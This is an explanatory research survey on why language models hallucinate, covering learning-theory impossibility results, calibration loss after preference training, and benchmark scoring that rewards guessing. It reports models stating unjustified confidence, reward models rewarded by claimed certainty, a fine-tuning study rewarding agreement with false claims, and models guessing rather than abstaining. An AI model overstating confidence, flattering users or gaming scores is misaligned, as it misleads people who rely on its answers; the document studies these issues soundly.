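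But no algorithm can reliably identify the language. The adversary can show −3, −2, −1 and upward until the algorithm guesses "−3 upward", which it must eventually do because that could be the correct answer. The adversary then shows −4 and continues upward until the algorithm guesses "−4 upward", and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary shows every integer, so the correct answer is "all integers", but the algorithm keeps returning to wrong guesses. E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that identifying a language from examples is impossible for most collections of interest.

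Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, by contrast, is possible for every collection of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t, their method takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that conflict with the examples. Of the consistent languages left, it keeps only those contained in every consistent language earlier on the list. It then outputs a string from the last language kept. After enough examples, the true language is always among those kept, and any kept language further down the list is contained in it, so the output is valid.

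The theorem guarantees only that errors eventually stop. If the list is infinite, there may be no fixed number of examples after which a user can trust the output. The method's output can also shrink to an ever smaller part of the language, a failure known in generative modeling as mode collapse.

### Validity against coverage

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of coverage is necessary. In the integer game, full coverage means that the algorithm could produce every valid number not yet shown. If the language is "all integers", the algorithm must be able to output −1,000, which would be invalid if the language were "−3 upward". An algorithm whose possible outputs always had exactly the right range would in effect have identified the language, which is impossible.

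Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if no algorithm can identify the languages in a collection, no generator in a broad class that includes next-token models can combine validity with full coverage. This holds even if the generator may miss a finite number of valid strings, provided the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, then found a collection on which no generator of any kind can achieve both. However, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that both are possible for every countable collection if the generator receives examples of invalid strings as well as valid ones.

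Partial coverage is much easier to achieve than full coverage. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, measure the share of the language that an algorithm names over an entire run. The original method's share can be zero. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei first guaranteed a valid generator a share of one eighth, and later one half. One half is the best possible guarantee, because the algorithm may not repeat the adversary's examples, which can take up the other half.

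The loss can be greater under a stricter measure that accounts for gaps anywhere in the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) shows that the best achievable share under this measure ranges from zero to one half, depending on the collection.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors to continue forever at a limited rate. This makes no difference for countable collections, where an algorithm can already succeed with a finite number of errors, but it can matter for uncountable ones. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but none can do better. On another collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

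These results don't contradict the promise of arbitrarily low error rates, because the rules differ. An algorithm in this game must name something at every step rather than abstain. The bad collections must also include languages that no program can recognise, because the set of all recognisable languages is countable. That makes the bad cases an unlikely explanation for a chatbot's wrong dates. They remain possible because, as Suzuki and colleagues warn, nobody can assume that the truth about the real world is computable.

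### Detecting hallucinations automatically

A developer might accept that a model makes errors and use another program to find them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives a growing list of true statements and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. The detector must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

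They prove that such a detector exists exactly when an algorithm could identify the language. The integer game shows why. A model that can produce any integer hallucinates if the language is "−3 upward" but not if it is "all integers". The adversary who defeated identification can use the same method to keep the detector changing its answer.

The problem disappears if the detector instead receives every integer in turn, each labelled valid or invalid. When it receives −4 labelled invalid, for example, it checks whether the model can produce −4 and, if so, reports a hallucination. Until it finds such a case, it reports that the model is sound. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable collection.

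Karbasi and colleagues take the result as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Kalavasis and colleagues do with their own result on invalid examples. It better supports the use of labelled errors. The theorem assumes that the labels are always correct and eventually cover every possible statement, whereas RLHF covers only a small sample of answers, and the answers people prefer may not be true. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it can cope with mistaken ones. Even with perfect labels, a detector's favourable verdict is always provisional, because the next label may reveal an error.

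The impossibility result also concerns a single verdict on everything a model can say. Given only true examples, a detector can treat any individual statement as unsupported until it appears among them. Its verdict on that statement will eventually be right and stay right, though many true statements may carry a warning for a long time. The theorem therefore does not rule out attaching a warning to each doubtful answer.

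### Which sense of elimination each theorem rules out

Most of these theorems rule out a combination of truthfulness with something else, such as answering every question.

| Result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Answering every question correctly, whatever the computable truth | Never being wrong, if the model may abstain |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Answering every question correctly in some worlds, for any model | Being wrong less often than any chosen limit, given enough sound data |
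| Imamura | Never being wrong while answering everything a formal theory settles | Never being wrong while answering less |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Producing only valid text while covering all of it, from valid examples alone | Producing only valid text, eventually, with partial coverage |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Staying below any chosen error limit, for some uncountable collections, without abstaining | Errors that eventually stop, for every countable collection |
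| Karbasi and colleagues | Reliably detecting from true examples alone whether a model is ever wrong | Detection with labelled errors, and warnings on single answers |

None of these results rules out a model that gives a warning whenever it is wrong. The memory limit that Guo and Li describe comes closest, because any warning based on confidence would miss some falsehoods. But more memory could reduce the number of these falsehoods, and a model could avoid stating them by answering fewer questions.

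## How training on human preferences erodes calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report includes two reliability diagrams for the same subset of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, based on the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 after pre-training alone and 0.074 after post-training, about ten times as high.

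GPT-4's base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so the model had not lost knowledge. But the calibration comparison covers only one model and one undisclosed training recipe, and it cannot show which part of post-training worsened calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that recent model reports omit calibration, so most of the controlled evidence comes from open models, whose base and post-trained versions anyone can download and compare.

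### Six models before and after post-training

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. People normally use post-trained models through a chat format, a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. To separate the effect of this format from the effect of training, the researchers ran each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format. The table gives ECE from the answer letters.

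| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63%, 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74%, 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68%, 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81%, 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49%, 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73%, 74% |
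| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68%, 73% |

Accuracy improved in all six models, but calibration got worse. The training itself accounts for 0.131 of the average rise in ECE, and the chat format for another 0.027. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, worsened in every model too. ECE nearly doubled in the larger Llama model and rose almost sevenfold in the smaller Gemma model, so different developers' training methods evidently have very different effects.

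### Confidence in their own answers

The chat format matters more when researchers ask a model how sure it is of an answer. As described earlier, P(True) was higher for answers in the assistant's turn than for identical answers in the user's message. The gap was wider when the model stated its confidence. Percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and phrases such as "high" or "very high" were 27 points higher once converted to numbers.

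Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly trusts its own output, as if having given an answer were evidence for it. But the researchers inserted the answers, including wrong ones the model would not have chosen, so an answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise the model's confidence in it.

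This suggests a simple fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model about it. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) for the six models.

| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

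With P(True), the fix removes on average about half of the calibration gap between the base and post-trained models. With phrases, it makes the post-trained models better calibrated on average than the base models, though neither is well calibrated. Results vary widely by model. The fix reduced the P(True) error of Llama 3.1 70B to 0.022, slightly below the base model's 0.027. It reduced the error of Gemma 3 4B only from 0.655 to 0.403, still far above the base model's 0.021.

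Part of the benefit may come from the design of the test. Because the models rated every option separately, including the wrong ones, anything that lowers confidence in all the options will reduce ECE. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100 per cent, but the average total, depending on the method, was between 198 and 315 per cent for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135 and 243 per cent for answers in the user's message. However, the fix also cut average ECE by 0.063 to 0.181 on a version of MMLU without listed options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the ordinary version, it cut ECE by 0.077 to 0.113.

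### Supervised fine-tuning compared with preference training

The comparison of six models cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training is responsible for the loss of calibration. To separate the two, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). As in their other experiments, they measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

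This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning minimises the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training, while DPO minimises a different loss. But the theory does not imply that DPO must harm calibration.

*Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) reports the same difference between training methods. In Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning cut calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Confidence became less reliable after DPO and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. To fix this, the paper proposes another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, using text the model generated itself.

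Two findings suggest that post-training doesn't always make models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that most miscalibrated post-trained models were overconfident, but that those reasoning step by step were underconfident on school-level maths problems and overconfident on competition-level ones. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call poor calibration after preference training "a universal issue", but they chose their four test models partly because these were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent.

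### What the reward does to probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not simply maximise the reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the text fluent and makes it harder to exploit flaws in the reward model. For a given prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving it, and r(y) is the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

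The best possible model has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. DPO is designed to reach the same solution. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives DPO's implicit reward as β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is the formula for π* rearranged, apart from a constant shared by all answers to the prompt.

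If one answer earns β more reward than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e, or about 2.7. An answer's truth affects this change only through the reward. So even a well-calibrated starting model will generally lose its calibration unless the reward happens to move probabilities in line with the evidence.

Suppose a base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent on a set of questions, and each answer is right exactly that often. Suppose also that people tend to prefer the answer that sounds most typical, so that the reward is β times the logarithm of the base model's probability. The formula then squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

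| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 10% | 2% | 10% |

Training leaves the model's most likely answer unchanged and still right 60 per cent of the time, but the model's confidence in it is now 18 points too high. A user who sees a single sampled answer is still more likely to get a correct one. That answer was right 46 per cent of the time before training (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) and is right 53 per cent of the time afterwards, because the model gives its less likely answers less often. With an even stronger reward for typicality, the share of correct answers approaches 60 per cent and the model's confidence approaches 100 per cent. Preference training can therefore reduce false statements and make calibration much worse at the same time.

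Other rewards harm calibration more. If raters like the second answer because it flatters them, and its reward is 2β higher than that of the others, its probability rises from 30 to 76 per cent, although it is still right only 30 per cent of the time.

### Preference collapse

The same formula shows how training can turn a mild preference into near-certainty. Developers typically train a reward model so that the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 70 per cent of people prefer the first answer, the difference should be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 70 per cent of the time, matching people's preferences. With β = 0.1, the odds that it gives the first answer rather than the second become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800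 to 1.

Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. The four models they tested fit this description, with ECE between 0.142 and 0.201 on a mixture of exam questions. Their explanation is plausible, but it assumes that a habit learned from comparisons of whole replies spreads to single letters, and another cause could produce much the same overconfidence.

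### Reward models that favour confident wording

Leng and colleagues looked for a more direct cause by testing how stated confidence affects the scores reward models give. They took pairs of replies from a public benchmark, one better and one worse, and made two copies of each reply. One copy ended with a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of ten) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward model ArmoRM gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy for 97 per cent of the better replies, which is reasonable, but also for 87 per cent of the worse ones.

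The reward model ArmoRM picked the better of two replies 92 per cent of the time when neither had a confidence score attached. When researchers gave the worse reply a high confidence score and the better reply a low one, ArmoRM picked the worse reply 59 per cent of the time. A DPO model used as a judge had the same bias in a much weaker form, preferring the high score for about 60 per cent of replies, whether they were good or bad. A language model trained against a judge like ArmoRM can earn more reward by claiming to be sure.

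It is less clear whether this happens in ordinary training. Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after RLHF and wrote that calibration got worse, but their detailed results are mixed. They tested each model with two ways of prompting on six sets of questions, and the ECE of stated confidence rose in 11 of the 24 cases and fell in 13. Rising accuracy partly explains the falls. On school-level maths with step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 55 to 74 per cent and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every level, accuracy and ECE add up to its average stated confidence, which was 98 per cent before and over 99 per cent after, so the ECE fell because the model became more accurate.

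The bias shows more clearly when the training prompts ask for a confidence score. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did so, while the reward model stayed the same. By the same calculation, the Llama model's average stated confidence on TruthfulQA was 87 per cent before RLHF, 89 per cent after ordinary RLHF and 99 per cent after this version. On an object-counting task, this last model got half the answers right, with an ECE of 0.497 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which are the scores of a model that claims complete confidence every time.

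RLHF can push a model towards either confident or hedged wording, depending on what the raters prefer and what they are instructed to reward. OpenAI warns that it can leave a model "excessively hedging" on harmless requests.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues propose to retrain the reward model with pairs of identical replies, so that it prefers high confidence on the better reply and low confidence on the worse one. Their alternative leaves the reward model alone. It strips the confidence score from the reply, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The final reward is

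r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a reply scores one point above average, claiming 90 per cent confidence adds 0.8 and claiming 10 per cent subtracts 0.8. For a reply one point below average, the signs are reversed.

Both methods lowered ECE without much loss of accuracy, but a model can have a low ECE even when its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. On common-sense questions that Llama answered directly, the second method cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 but only raised AUROC from 0.582 to 0.584. On science questions, the first method gave Mistral 7B an almost perfect ECE of 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely above chance, which makes it similar to the flat model described earlier. A version of the first method for DPO improved both measures when Mistral reasoned step by step on school maths, cutting ECE from 0.418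 to 0.189 and raising AUROC from 0.525 to 0.718.

Neither method needs anyone to check the answers. This saves labor, but it also means that the language model learns to base its stated confidence on the reward model's score for a reply. If the reward model gives a false reply a high score, the corrected reward encourages the language model to state it with more confidence.

### Rewarding agreement with errors

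Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, found little change in calibration after rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with false claims, which ought to be especially harmful if preference training damages calibration by rewarding the wrong things. The model received +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for confident language. After 750 steps of GRPO, its ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). A control model, which received supervised fine-tuning on trivia with correct answers, had an ECE of 0.099.

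The "collapse" in the title therefore did not occur. But the result does not show that sycophantic rewards are harmless, because the training was probably too brief to change the model much. By the formula above, with the experiment's β of 0.1, a reward gap of 2 should eventually multiply the odds of agreeing by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. The starting model also seems to have had some post-training already. Sahoo calls it raw and pre-trained in one place and instruction-tuned in another, and before the experiment it corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts.

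### What rescaling can recover

Some of the damage is easy to reverse. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each trained probability and restores the original figures exactly. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that adjusting the temperature largely repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models. But a single temperature cannot change which answer is most probable, so it cannot correct the model that learned to favour flattering answers.

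Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. They fine-tuned each preference-trained model on 3,000 exam questions paired with the correct answer letters, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Each cell below gives ECE first on new questions from the same exams, then on science questions from a different exam.

| Model | After preference training | With temperature scaling | With fine-tuning |
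|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42 and 60 per cent of the calibration error on familiar exams. On the different exam it removed anywhere from 12 per cent for Olmo to 74 per cent for Vicuna, so a correction may work poorly on questions unlike those used to fit it. Fine-tuning reduced the error more than temperature scaling did for every model on the familiar exams, and for Olmo and Mistral on the different exam. It also kept most of the gains from preference training. When GPT-4 compared replies from the fine-tuned and original models, it preferred the fine-tuned model between 46 and 62 per cent of the time.

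Further fine-tuning improved accuracy but worsened calibration. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the models on the text of the questions, the Llama model's accuracy on the familiar exams rose from 62 to 83 per cent, but its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.090, even with a penalty for miscalibration. Without the penalty, accuracy reached 90 per cent and calibration was poor. With the penalty alone, the model answered at random, which gave it nearly perfect calibration and an accuracy of 25 per cent.

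Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, adjusts each option's probability using the original probabilities of all four, so it can change which answer is most probable. Sahoo fitted it on 200 questions and tested it on 800 others. For the model that had learned to agree, ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 and accuracy rose by three percentage points. Sahoo concludes that rescaling cannot fully undo the damage, since the control model ended at 0.037. But a gap of 0.005 on 800 questions is weak evidence, and the model without any extra training ended at 0.060, worse than both.

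All these experiments used multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities of a few letters are available. They are weak evidence about a chatbot's free-form replies, and many developers do not publish token probabilities. For such models, researchers have hoped that stated confidence survives preference training better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude in *Just Ask for Calibration*, using three sets of questions that included trivia and common misconceptions. They found that the confidence the models stated in words was usually better calibrated than their probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

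Newer open models showed the opposite pattern. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the average ECE of six post-trained models was more than twice as high when confidence was taken from stated percentages or phrases as when it was taken from answer letters. The two studies used different models, questions and set-ups, so their results do not flatly contradict each other. Still, asking a post-trained model for its confidence may not give a reliable figure.

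*DiCal* (2026), which proposes another way to correct the confidence of post-trained models, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

### Fewer errors with weaker warnings

However, there is evidence that preference training makes models more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI saw large improvements after RLHF. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the post-trained model chose "yes" over the familiar saying that you can't. But when asked for the surname of a guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it still answered Presley instead of Perkins. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the post-training data, so some of the gain may be spurious.

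Experiments by Leng and colleagues support a smaller effect. RLHF raised accuracy on TruthfulQA in three of four comparisons, by one to five percentage points, and lowered it slightly in the fourth. DPO raised Mistral's accuracy by five to six points. The models had to answer the questions, so these scores measure how often a model picks the true answer, not how often it expresses uncertainty.

Across the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, post-training and the chat format together cut wrong answers from 32 to 27 per cent, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy more than tripled. Fewer errors help a user who reads only the answers, but a user who checks only answers below a fixed level of confidence could easily let more errors through than before.

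## How accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know", and many post-training methods reduce hallucination. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers judge whether a model has improved. Most headline results are accuracy scores, the share of all questions a model answers correctly. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A method that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" therefore doesn't raise accuracy, and it lowers accuracy whenever it also replaces a right answer. Because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, they tend to end up with models that guess.

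### Why guessing always wins

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, and a test-taker who knows this is unsure of the answer. At least one answer on the finite list of possible answers is right, so the answers' chances of being right add up to at least 1, and at least one answer has a chance above zero. Guessing that answer has an expected score equal to its chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero, so guessing is better whatever the test-taker believes.

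A blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 10 points and makes about 3,640 false statements, while a model that abstains scores zero. As OpenAI notes in the 2025 preprint, accuracy scores reward guessing even when a model has search tools, because guessing is still the best option when a search finds nothing.

The proof covers only the choice between answering and abstaining. If a grader only checks for the right date, "10 September, but I'm guessing" gets the same score as "10 September". Accuracy scoring neither rewards nor penalizes such a warning, so it explains why models answer when they should abstain better than it explains why they leave the warning out.

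OpenAI also argues in the preprint that adding a good hallucination test would not be enough. If a model starts too many replies with "Certainly", developers can fix the habit with a single test, because dropping the word barely affects other scores. But abstaining can lower a model's accuracy on almost every other test.

### Ten popular benchmarks

To see how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each use their own questions. Together, the four leaderboards use ten different tests.

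| How the test is scored | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam (partly multiple choice) | None |
| Automatic checks of the output | SWE-bench, IFEval | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

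Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its grading instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which could describe "I don't know". Language models do some of the grading on other tests and sometimes accept long wrong answers, so a bluff can earn a point.

The review covers only the best-known scores at one point in time. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and some reward abstaining. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The argument also matters more for tests of factual knowledge than for a test like IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas.

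### One test, two rankings

SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions mentioned earlier, shows how much the scoring rule matters. Wei and colleagues (2024) designed it to grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*), and wanted models to skip questions they were unsure of. But developers often quote accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA without mentioning a scoring rule. The last two rows of the table give points per 100 questions.

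| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini wins by 4.6 points when there is no penalty for wrong answers, but loses by 51.4 when each wrong answer loses 1 point. Even a penalty of 0.09 points would reverse the ranking, because o4-mini's 4.6 extra right answers come with 56 extra wrong ones. With a 1-point penalty, both models score below zero, which is worse than a model that never answered.

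Kalai and colleagues then told both models never to abstain. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent, but its error rate rose to 76.7 per cent. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got only about 6 more right. When it could abstain, 43 per cent of its answers had been right. GPT-5-mini had evidently been skipping questions it was less likely to get right, and doing so lowered its accuracy score.

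### The threshold rule

A penalty for errors also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose L points and an abstention earn 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that value t, the confidence threshold. Solving for L gives

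L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50 per cent therefore corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75 per cent to a penalty of 3, and 90 per cent to a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

Other scoring scales give the same rule. Kalai and colleagues mostly use a scale that gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so the expected score from answering is p − t. At a threshold of 85 per cent, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

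Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several exams including India's JEE entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose open rubrics, which state in the question how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. They suggest adding these rubrics to established benchmarks like SWE-bench instead of building more hallucination tests.

If a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, a model that abstains often may score best under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains under another. A single model can do best under every penalty if the test states it, because the model can adjust how often it abstains. OpenAI calls this behavioural calibration in the preprint. The model must answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold, but it doesn't have to report a confidence figure.

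### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a hallucination-reducing method look worthwhile. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The method was a simple consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

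Each cell gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | No rubric, no penalty | No rubric, penalty of 1 | Rubric, no penalty | Rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
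| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns give scores for the same answers, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. The check cut Gemini's errors from 28 to 9 per cent, GPT-5's from 44 to 14, Grok's from 47 to 15 and Claude's from 30 to 20. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score under every penalty tested.

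That result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the gains in the third column come from a different method. When there was no penalty, the rubric required the model to always answer, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The second column also shows that penalising errors is enough to favour the check, even if the model isn't told about the penalty.

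Stating the penalty in the prompt did change the models' behaviour, however. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes their scores without the check under the two highest penalties.

| Model | Penalty of 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty of 9 (threshold 90%) |
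|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Every score is below zero, so each model would have scored higher by never answering. Claude's score of −1.01 means it answered at least 11 per cent of all questions wrongly, despite instructions to abstain unless it was at least 90 per cent likely to be right.

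Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. A model could also score below zero if it judged its chances correctly but failed to apply the threshold. Moon tested for this second problem in twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same wording for the rule. Average abstention fell from 24 to 19 per cent as the threshold rose from 50 to 90 per cent, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds.

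Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" had a much larger effect, raising abstention from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 75 per cent. But with that line in the prompt, the threshold itself made almost no difference. Raising it from 50 to 90 per cent changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent hardly changed how often they withheld their own answers.

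These models were much smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which did respond to the threshold. Still, Moon's results show that a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model follows the rule. Moon also cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of only 10 per cent, so models can also abstain too often.

### Whether benchmarks cause the guessing

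The proof shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it does not show that this reward is why today's chatbots guess. OpenAI concedes on its page about the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed explanation is that developers want high scores and therefore make choices that produce models that guess. Testing this directly would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues did not do.

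There is better evidence that rewards during training affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" shifts the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. These results are not evidence that public benchmarks determine what developers reward.

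Accuracy scores may make models that often abstain less attractive to build, but the models in the *Nature* paper suggest that developers can still build them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than o4-mini. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered when the prompt stated no rule.

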